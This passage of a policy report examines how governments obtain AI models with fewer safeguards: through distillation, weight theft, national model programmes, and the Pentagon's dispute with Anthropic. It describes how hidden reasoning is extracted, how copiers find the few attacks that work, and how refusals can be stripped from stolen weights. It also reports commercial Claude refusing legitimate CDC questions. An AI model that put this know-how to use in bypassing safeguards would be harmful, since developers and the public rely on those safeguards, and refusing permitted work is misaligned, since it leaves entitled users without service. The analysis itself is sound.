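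Even without the advisory's mistaken claims, the evidence shows that several Chinese developers have harvested American models on a very large scale, against the owners' rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each described such campaigns separately. The harvesting probably makes the Chinese models better and cheaper than they would otherwise be. It could matter most at Alibaba, because at Lambert's rate 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens, enough to be useful in pre-training too. But Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the president in April that the copies don't have the full capabilities of the originals. People in the Chinese industry attribute some of their models' performance to better algorithms and model designs, which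 would also help explain why Chinese developers get so much out of so little computing.

### Will better defences lengthen the lag?

American developers now hide their models' reasoning and show users a summary. The hidden text is valuable to anyone trying to copy a model because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI has tested how much difference the hidden text makes.

The researchers started each training run from the same pre-trained student model and fine-tuned it on a stronger "teacher" model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. They trained one version on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what an ordinary user sees (the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools). OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning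 usually did better on the cyber tests.

The researchers then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student that had seen the exact reasoning led only when the models could use the largest amount of computing tested. With less computing, the student trained on ordinary user-visible material did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions only that the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets, which makes the result sound stronger than it was. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities.

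That conclusion is reasonable but modest. Both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment measures only what hidden reasoning adds to visible answers. A company that does its own reinforcement learning can apparently make up for much of the hidden reasoning it can't see. But the remaining advantage appears when a lot of computing is used, and a well-funded attacker, such as an intelligence service working on an important target, will use as much as it can.

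OpenAI has become much better at hiding its models' reasoning. In its internal tests, automated attacks recovered the reasoning behind an earlier request 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI presented on 17 November 2026. For reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If the 54.0% and 0.2% rates held for every request, a copier would need 270 times as many requests to get the same amount of reasoning, and the extra traffic would make the copier easier to catch.

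Real copiers may do better than the average attack, because they can look for the few approaches that work and repeat them. Anthropic describes one company that tried more than 12,000 different requests, nearly all of which failed, and then ran a larger campaign with the ones that worked. OpenAI wrote both the new test and the new defence, and no outsider has reported repeating the measurement.

Developers can also subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, as the three agencies recommend. One method, *Antidistillation Sampling*, makes a model's reasoning less useful as training data. In one experiment, it cut the accuracy of a model trained on that reasoning from 62% to about 45%. But the researcher who presented the method was sure that copiers could get around it. Customers wrongly suspected of copying also get worse answers.

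Z.ai's failed attempt to copy Fable 5 is the best evidence so far that defences work against a real copier. Their main weakness is that a copier can switch to models with weaker protection, as Z.ai did. To prevent this, American developers would all have to defend their models about equally well, including on the cloud services that resell them. CNAS points out that Amazon promises customers not to share their requests with the model's developer, so the developer may not see distillation there at all. Copiers could also still use older models, material they have already collected, and open-weight models, whose owners can record everything they produce.

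Better defences will therefore probably add weeks or a few months to the lag, and will most affect followers that can't do much reinforcement learning of their own. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured the effect. OpenAI only introduced its new protections in November, so they can't have influenced any of the lags measured in 2026. If they matter a lot, the effect should be visible in the open-weight models of mid-2027. The governments most affected would be those that do no distillation and wait for Chinese developers to publish.

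### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once and doesn't need a base model or further training. The copy will still refuse some requests, but a competent team can remove the refusals as it would from a downloaded model. Unlike distillation, theft also works on a model the developer hasn't released.

The standard analysis of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues wrote in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and sorted attackers into five classes by how much effort each attacker can put into one operation.

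| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | days | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | weeks | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | 10 | months | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state service, ordinary operation | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the few most capable states, top priority | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

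Each of the five classes has a matching security level. A developer at level 3, for example, could probably stop most attackers up to class 3, but not a determined state service. Nevo and colleagues thought that some protections needed for level 5 didn't exist yet, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and explicitly excluded states that specifically target the company.

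AI is also making the table out of date, because the table measures attackers by their staff. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group and several criminals who each used Claude to attack many victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A service with the staff for a class 3 operation may now be able to attempt something closer to class 4.

In the known cases, people took technical information rather than frontier weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly involved with companies in China. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. *The New York Times*,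 which broke the story a year later, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and that the company believed he was a private individual.

Some model weights have also leaked. Copies of Meta's first Llama model spread online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the recipients already had the files, so no outsider had to break into the developer. Any developer that gives copies of its best model to partners or allied governments would face the same risk.

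Criminals also steal access to models. Anthropic found that members of an extortion group had used a stolen customer key to Claude for about three weeks. A stolen key gives the thief a powerful model for a while, but the safeguards stay on and the developer can cancel the key.

State services are harder to stop because they have more ways in. They can buy or discover unknown software flaws, tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre, or recruit an employee, and they can threaten that employee's relatives at home. They can also wait out a common defence, which is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Even at one megabyte a second, a 750-gigabyte file takes less than nine days to copy. A criminal group usually moves to an easier victim after a few failures, but a service with orders to get one particular model has to keep trying. It also doesn't have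 to worry about arrest if it works from its own territory.

The developer has to keep the weights in use. It serves millions of customers from many machines, often in other companies' data centres, and its engineers and researchers need access to the weights. It could keep them much more secure if it gave up most of the revenue from the model.

The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is only mildly reassuring, because an intelligence service that had succeeded would want to keep it secret so that the victim didn't improve its security and other states didn't ask for a share. The same secrecy would probably keep a stolen model with one government and perhaps a close ally, whereas anyone with a server can run a distilled model that its developer publishes. Few states can mount a class 4 operation against an American AI company, and several of them are American allies with a lot to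 lose if caught.

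## National model programmes outside the United States and China

A government that has no frontier developer and cannot steal a model can still fund its own. The index used in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* listed 50 government-backed language models outside the United States and China by January 2026. This table compares six programmes that differ in method. The developers of Falcon, Apertus and the South Korean models trained them from scratch, while Taiwan, Singapore and Ukraine mostly retrained foreign open-weight models.

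| Programme | Dates | Money | Chips | Builders | Distance from the best models of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, UAE | since 2023 | undisclosed, probably large | about 256 Nvidia H100s for the newest model in late 2024 | a state research institute, on Amazon's cloud | no direct measure; the small cluster suggests a large gap |
| Apertus, Switzerland | published September 2025 | about $12–18 million of computing | up to 4,096 GH200s | core team of 17 and about 70 others | level with open models of its own size; a year and a half or more behind in reasoning |
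| National model project, South Korea | since June 2025 | mostly support in chips | 768, then 1,000 B200s | competing company teams | best model 10th in the world in August 2026 |
| TAIDE, Taiwan | since 2023 | $7.4 million | H100s in a national centre | a government project | probably close to its base, Meta's Llama |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | since 2023 | $52 million | A100s on Amazon's cloud | a government-funded team | well behind GPT-4 overall |
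| Siaivo, Ukraine | since June 2025 | undisclosed, paid by a phone company | Google's at first, then local ones | the phone company Kyivstar, with over 70 outside reviewers | unfinished |

### What Switzerland got for its money

Apertus is the best documented of the six. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published it in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, together with the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 million chip-hours. They think that a team with everything in working order could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate that Anthropic's figures for altering GLM-5.3 imply, the 6 million chip-hours would cost $12 million and the 90-day run about $18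 million. Salaries, experiments and failed starts would add to that.

Keeping the machine running was part of the difficulty. Early runs suffered from a faulty chip driver, an operating system bug that crashed whole computers, and mismatched versions of the software that lets the chips communicate. Something failed every few hours, so the engineers worked out how often to save the model's state to lose the least work. People usually acquire this kind of practical skill, called tacit knowledge, by doing the work. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote much of it down, so the next government to try can avoid some of the same mistakes.

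Apertus is a middling model. It matched or beat other open models of its size in several tests, but the leading models are much larger. The 2025 report listed step-by-step reasoning as future work, though OpenAI had released a model with this ability in 2024. Apertus gained it in July 2026 with version 1.5, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that after a year the model had passed four million downloads but was still weak at key tasks, and that its makers had never meant it to rival ChatGPT.

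The Swiss team also accepted handicaps that another government might not. It used only openly available text, dropped pages from website owners who had since opted out of AI training, filtered out toxic and personal material, and took about 40% of the text from languages other than English. A ministry that ignored copyright and cared only about ability would probably get a somewhat more capable model for the same money, but it would still get a much better one by downloading GLM-5.3.

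The UAE seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It trained the Falcon models from scratch, mostly on English text. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) lists about 256 H100 chips for the newest Falcon model at the time. Training Apertus on that many chips would have taken about 2.7 years, so the Emirati model was probably small by frontier standards. In September 2025, the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released K2-Think, a flagship reasoning model. They built it on the weights of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, even though the UAE had money and had trained models from scratch before.

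### South Korea raises its bid

South Korea, by contrast, required original models. In June 2025 the science ministry launched a contest to build a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, for fine-tuning foreign models when the rules required training from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. SK Telecom, which remained in the contest, had a model with 519 billion parameters at that stage, which the company called the most of any Korean model.

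In the second round, in August, the start-up Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that this ranked it 10th in the world and first outside the United States and China. The ministry still eliminated Motif because it did worse on practical use, and expert and user assessments together counted for more than benchmarks. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) lists the three survivors' scores as 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Nine models ranked above Motif, so the leader scored at least 47, and each survivor had at most 79% of the leader's score. A percentage of an index score is a crude measure, but by this measure the survivors were far below the 95% target.

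By then the ministry had concluded that its plan was too small. The second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that global competition had entered a different phase since Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A target set as a share of the leading model's performance rises whenever the leading developer releases a better model.

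In October the ministry announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state equity. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The data alone would cost almost $600 million, more than 30 times the cost of repeating the Apertus run. Companies that join have to match the state's investment, which would bring the total to about $7 billion if they match it one for one.

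South Korea's project needs parliament to approve its budget in December 2026, after which the ministry could name a lead developer in February and begin in March 2027, according to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). That leaves less than three years to the end of 2029. The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. South Korea has some of the strongest technology companies outside the United States and China, and it is preparing to spend billions on a model comparable to those it can already download. The spending makes sense if the government is worried that the downloads will stop, or doesn't want Chinese weights in its security agencies, but it is a slow and expensive way to get a capable model without safeguards by 2029.

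Some Korean experts doubt that the older contest should continue alongside the frontier model project. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, whatever the older contest has produced. The ministry now wants the older contest to produce models for particular industries.

### Building on someone else's weights

TAIDE, Taiwan's Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, cost $7.4 million. Its developers further trained Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on government and media texts in traditional Chinese. This added knowledge of Taiwan, but there is no reason to think it made the models much more capable in general, so TAIDE was roughly as far behind the frontier as Llama.

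Singapore first trained its own models from scratch, then adapted existing ones. The first SEA-LION models had 3 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on 980 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Apertus used. GPT-4 was much better overall, though SEA-LION was better at judging the emotional tone of texts in Southeast Asian languages. For the second version, the team started from Llama 3 and added regional-language data, and for the third it used Google's Gemma 2. It has since adapted Apertus too. A team that works this way can switch to a better base model whenever one appears and keep its own data, which is probably its most valuable asset.

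Even adapting an existing model can take a long time, as Ukraine's experience shows. In June 2025, the country's digital ministry and Kyivstar agreed to adapt Gemma into a national model, since named Siaivo ("radiance"). Kyivstar builds and pays for the model because wartime funds have to go to defence, as the minister Mykhailo Fedorov explains in UNN's *Ukrainian LLM to enter beta testing in spring 2026*. The partners wanted a first version by December 2025 and public testing by the end of spring 2026. In June 2026 they were still training a 4-billion-parameter trial model to practise before paying for a larger one, according to Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026). The ministry now plans to finish a test version by the end of December 2026 and open it to the public in January 2027, the same outlet reports in *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної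 LLM "Сяйво"*.

The data has been the hardest part. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) describes material from about 90 institutions, including more than 10 terabytes from the state archives, some of it still on paper. InternetUA also reported that in November the developers were looking for volunteers to compare scanned documents with the text software had extracted from them. The team is building on Google's Gemma 3, and Google has since moved on to Gemma 4.

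The developer of a free program removed Gemma 4's refusals within 90 minutes of the model's release, while Siaivo has taken a year and a half so far. The two projects have different aims. Making a model fluent in a country's language, law and history requires archives, lawyers and reviewers, but a ministry that only wants a model to stop refusing needs none of these. A national programme's slow progress is therefore poor evidence that the country would be slow to get a model without safeguards.

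### When $100 million buys a frontier model

How many governments could train a strong model from scratch by 2029 depends mainly on how fast the price falls. Suppose that a developer finished a frontier model at the start of 2026 and spent $500 million on it, which is within the "hundreds of millions" that the International AI Safety Report gives for a leading model. The formula given earlier for a follower's lag also works for a government with $100 million, a fifth of that cost. If *r* is the factor by which the cost of reaching the same ability falls every year, the government has to wait

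$$t = \frac{\log 5}{\log r}$$

years. Published estimates of *r* differ widely: about 3, about 6, and between 16 and 60 for "catch-up", meaning the rate at which later developers have matched a level that others had already reached. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a model that cost $1 billion.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Wait, $500 million model | $100 million is enough in | Wait, $1 billion model | $100 million is enough in |
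|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 18 months | June 2027 | 25 months | February 2028 |
| 6× | 11 months | November 2026 | 15 months | April 2027 |
| 16× | 7 months | about August 2026 | 10 months | October 2026 |
| 60× | 5 months | May 2026 | 7 months | July 2026 |

Most of the spread in the wait comes from the efficiency rate. Lowering that rate from 60 to 3 makes the wait nearly four times as long, while doubling the cost of the original model lengthens the wait by less than half.

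The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The lower ones are closer to measuring progress in training methods, meaning how much less computing a developer would need for the same result with this year's methods than with last year's. The catch-up rates measure what followers have achieved in practice, including any help from published methods, better data and the outputs of stronger models. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 would imply an even higher rate, more than 120-fold a year, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5's computing is right.

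The right rate for a government therefore depends on how much outside help it accepts. If South Korea forbids its teams to start from foreign weights and keeps out distilled data, it should expect a rate nearer to 3 or 6. A government that distils from every model it can reach and builds on the best open weights can hope for the higher rates, but then it isn't really training from scratch, and it depends on the same few developers as everybody else.

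The choice of rate matters more as frontier models become more expensive. Suppose a model finished at the end of 2027 costs $5 billion. If the cost of the same ability falls 3× a year, $100 million will be enough in the summer of 2031, and at 6×, in March 2030. Both dates are too late for a forecast that ends in 2029. At 16×, $100 million will be enough by the end of May 2029, and at 60×, in December 2028. Anyone who expects many governments to train such a model by 2029 is in effect assuming one of the faster catch-up rates.

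The calculation leaves out the falling price of computing. If chips' performance per dollar doubles every two years, as it has in the past, the 18-month wait in the first row shrinks to 13 months. The calculation also assumes that the government has a team and a cluster ready when the price reaches $100 million, though few governments do.

### Chips, people and suppliers

At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million of them, about eight times what the main Apertus run used. Using them up in 90 days would take about 23,000 chips. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus, is one of the ten most powerful in the world, but it has only 10,752 chips, and other scientists need them too.

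By one count, the United States and China hold more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. In Chavez's 2024 survey, Denmark's new Gefion supercomputer had 1,528 H100 chips, France was adding 1,456 to its Jean Zay machine, and Japan was installing about 3,000 of a newer type. Using all of Gefion, Denmark could repeat the Apertus training run in about eight months, but a run using the full 50 million chip-hours would take nearly four years. Quite a few states can therefore train a model like Apertus on their own machines, but very few could train one at the 2026 frontier.

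A government can rent computers instead of buying them, as Singapore and the UAE did from Amazon. Ukraine is using Google's computers for the first stage of training and plans to move to machines in Ukraine afterwards, according to Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025). Once a government has the finished weights on its own machines, the cloud company has no control over them. But a cloud company can refuse a customer or end a contract, and American export rules affect who can buy enough advanced chips to avoid renting.

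Skilled people are also scarce, and they can move abroad. Someone who has trained a large model in Lausanne or Seoul has the experience that American companies pay most for. Chavez writes that Canada's government worries that researchers who lack computing power at home will be drawn to other countries. Recruitment can also work in the other direction. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that Upstage planned to hire well-known scholars from Stanford and New York University. Small programmes are the most exposed, because if a few engineers left a core team of 17, the team would lose much of its practical knowledge.

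Programmes that avoid these costs by retraining a published model depend on very few suppliers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found 36 uses of a named base model in 23 projects. Llama accounts for 14 of them, Mistral's models for 7, Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5. American companies supplied the model in nearly two-thirds of the 36 uses. Qwen gained one new project every quarter in 2025, in Thailand, the UAE and Uganda, while no new project in the index had chosen Mistral since February of that year.

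Two of these suppliers now withhold the weights of some of their best models. Alibaba did so with its newest flagship. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, after internal tests found that, before safeguards, its chemical and biological abilities exceeded Meta's threshold for high risk.

If every leading developer stopped publishing model weights, governments would keep the ones they had already downloaded. They could still modify GLM-5.3 and train it further, but they would no longer get a large free improvement every few months. Governments without a frontier developer would then fall further behind, perhaps by nearly a month every month for those that can't improve the models much themselves. A shortage of new weights would limit most governments more than any safeguard in the weights they already have.

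The national programmes could make up part of the shortfall. According to the index, 43 of the 50 language models have open weights or will have them, including nearly all of those trained from scratch. If one government trained a strong model and published it, that would restore the supply for everyone, whether or not the model had safeguards. South Korea's frontier project is the most obvious candidate, if it works and the ministry decides to publish. Apertus is the likelier source in the short term. Version 2.0 is in training on thousands of chips and should come out in early 2027, with more emphasis on programming and on carrying out long tasks alone. As with GLM-5.3, that emphasis could also bring some skill at building exploits, though Apertus starts from a much lower level.

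### What these governments are trying to get

Governments mostly justify these programmes by citing language, culture, the economy and independence from foreign suppliers. Taiwan wanted an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to uphold "core socialist values". It also had reason to worry about influence through training data. In 2023 a separate model from Taiwan's national academy, when asked about National Day, answered 1 October, which is China's National Day. Its training data from China probably contributed to the mistake.

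Fear of being cut off has grown since then. Imanol Schlag, who helps lead Apertus, justified the Swiss project by saying that access to international AI isn't guaranteed. Blick gives the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models as the best-known example of losing access. Australia's science agency had warned earlier that foreign models might become too expensive or inaccessible, or might suddenly change. A country that trains its own model keeps its access even if the model refuses every request that Claude refuses.

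Many of these developers add restrictions. The Swiss team removed toxic text from the training data, trained the model to follow a charter on controversial topics, and manually tested before release whether it would help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The 70 experts in Ukraine's programme include reviewers for ethics and law. The South Korean ministry praised LG's model for its risk management.

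SEA-LION's developers complained of a "West Coast American bias" in American models, and Chavez reads this as unease about the models' guardrails as well as their data. But a government that dislikes American guardrails may want different ones. Some will want the model censored so that it doesn't criticise the ruling party or the royal family, and will end up with a model that refuses more than the original did. By the definition used here, such a model still has safeguards for an ordinary citizen, although the ministry that holds the weights could remove the restrictions from its own copy.

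Chavez observed in 2024 that very few governments publicly mentioned defence or intelligence when they built AI infrastructure, but thought they probably had such aims. Public mentions have since become easier to find. South Korea's ministry cites national security and cyber threats as reasons for the frontier project, and Ukraine expects military as well as civilian demand for its model. Neither statement amounts to a plan to remove safeguards, because armed forces also need models for translation, logistics and paperwork.

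An index of national programmes would probably not show a government's plan to get a model without safeguards. Only three of the 50 models are clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, and the Omani and Vietnamese models serve government offices. A ministry that wanted a model without safeguards for intelligence work would not need to hold a contest, publish a charter or let citizens vote on the name, as Ukraine did. It could run GLM-5.3 on a server without telling anyone. A national programme adds a domestic team that knows how to train models, which the government can later ask for a private version with fewer limits.

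## Governments with frontier developers at home: the United States and China

A government with a frontier developer on its own territory can seek a model with fewer limits without copying a model, stripping its safeguards or training its own. It can buy a less restricted version, negotiate over the remaining limits, or try to force the developer to drop them. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, bought from and negotiated with Anthropic for about two years, then threatened the company with legal compulsion in February 2026. The two sides went to court, which is why an unusual amount is public about what a military gets when it buys a frontier model.

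### What the Pentagon already had

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. When Anthropic announced the models that June, it advertised that they refuse less when working with classified material. The fullest account of their other limits is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

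| Kind of limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training, in the weights | Refuses many harmful requests | Still there, but the model refuses less |
| Software around the model | Detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy, in the contract | A long list of banned uses | A shorter list, which still bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

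Unlike the other two limits, the usage policy is a contractual promise. It doesn't stop the model from answering a forbidden request, as training the model to refuse would. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it can't directly check whether the Pentagon keeps the promise. The California court found it undisputed that the company can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

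The Pentagon therefore had something close to a safeguard-free model before the dispute began. No filter blocked its requests, and the developer didn't monitor its use. The model still had some trained refusals, which a government with the weights can remove cheaply. But the Pentagon gets Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, and using a model on a partner's system doesn't in itself give it weights it can retrain.

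Trained refusals did obstruct government work once, in 2025, when commercial Claude refused some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. The company also relaxed its contracts over time. In 2024 it let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but still ruled out malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the Pentagon's usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations.

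Not every government version of a model refuses fewer requests than the public one. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, introduced in January 2025, mainly let agencies run the company's ordinary models in their own part of Microsoft's cloud so that they could meet security rules.

The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests. After approval, the checks on how staff use the model are the same as for everything else the armed forces do: the department's own lawyers and inspectors, Congress, and the courts if somebody sues.

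### Two limits and a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the two bans, giving a different reason for each. On weapons, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models weren't reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

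Amodei objected to mass surveillance in principle. American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A powerful model could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, for the whole population at once. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up with AI.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. Parnell and Amodei can't both be right about whether mass surveillance is legal unless they mean different things by surveillance. Amodei's example was an agency analysing records it had lawfully bought, which a clause allowing all lawful uses would not prevent.

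The Pentagon objected mainly to Anthropic, rather than the department, deciding when exceptions were allowed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. A military planner could reasonably find that intolerable. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called his concerns "understandable", and told him that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

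Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

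On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation became formal, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying they were "very close".

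Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It has survived comfortably so far. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. But a court order had blocked the broadest measures since March, so this doesn't show that the threat was empty. A smaller company with more of its business in defence might well have given in by the deadline.

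### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Hours after he broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal.

OpenAI published its own account of that deal the next day. It accepted the lawful-use language but said it shared Anthropic's objections to domestic mass surveillance and to models directing autonomous weapons. It said it would enforce these limits by keeping its models in the cloud, running its own safety software around them and involving staff with security clearances. It also said it was not giving the Pentagon models without safety training. In a leaked memo to Anthropic employees, Amodei called these protections "safety theater".

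If OpenAI's description is accurate, its deal leaves more working safeguards in place than Claude Gov had, because OpenAI kept some control over the safety software. It accepted looser terms than Anthropic, which had no means of enforcing its stricter ones. Outsiders can't check how effective OpenAI's control is because they can't see what the software blocks on a classified system.

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised Anthropic's concerns. He was bargaining, and OpenAI says it did raise them, but the Pentagon did have other suppliers to turn to. A refusal by one developer does little to hinder a government when three others are bidding.

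Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The company briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. By then, the Pentagon had formally declared the company a security risk.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It won one case and lost the other.

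In California, Lin ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael had warned of backdoors and of the company disabling Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with the next version before delivering it. Lin permanently blocked the designation under that statute, the ban on business with contractors, and the agency orders cutting Anthropic off. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

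On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that because the act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", it applies even if the supplier has no hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't touch the model afterwards.

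The majority cited Claude's refusals at the CDC as evidence, as the law firm Steptoe describes in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A dispute about contract terms therefore ended in a ruling about what Anthropic had trained into the model. That ruling could matter more than the fate of Anthropic's contract. If a trained refusal can count as a security risk, any developer that wants defence work has a reason to supply a version of its model with as few refusals as possible, regardless of its contract terms.

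That reasoning has no obvious limit. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both concerns apply to every large language model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

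The courts also disagreed about the motive. The majority in Washington thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, while Lin thought the company's statements to the press had. Michael's memorandum partly supports both views, because he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in public. Lin's reading is somewhat more convincing, because Anthropic's terms had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern.

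In December 2026 the designation upheld by the D.C. Circuit is still in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts and order contractors to remove it from their work for the department, but civilian agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to hear this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

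### Who should decide what is allowed

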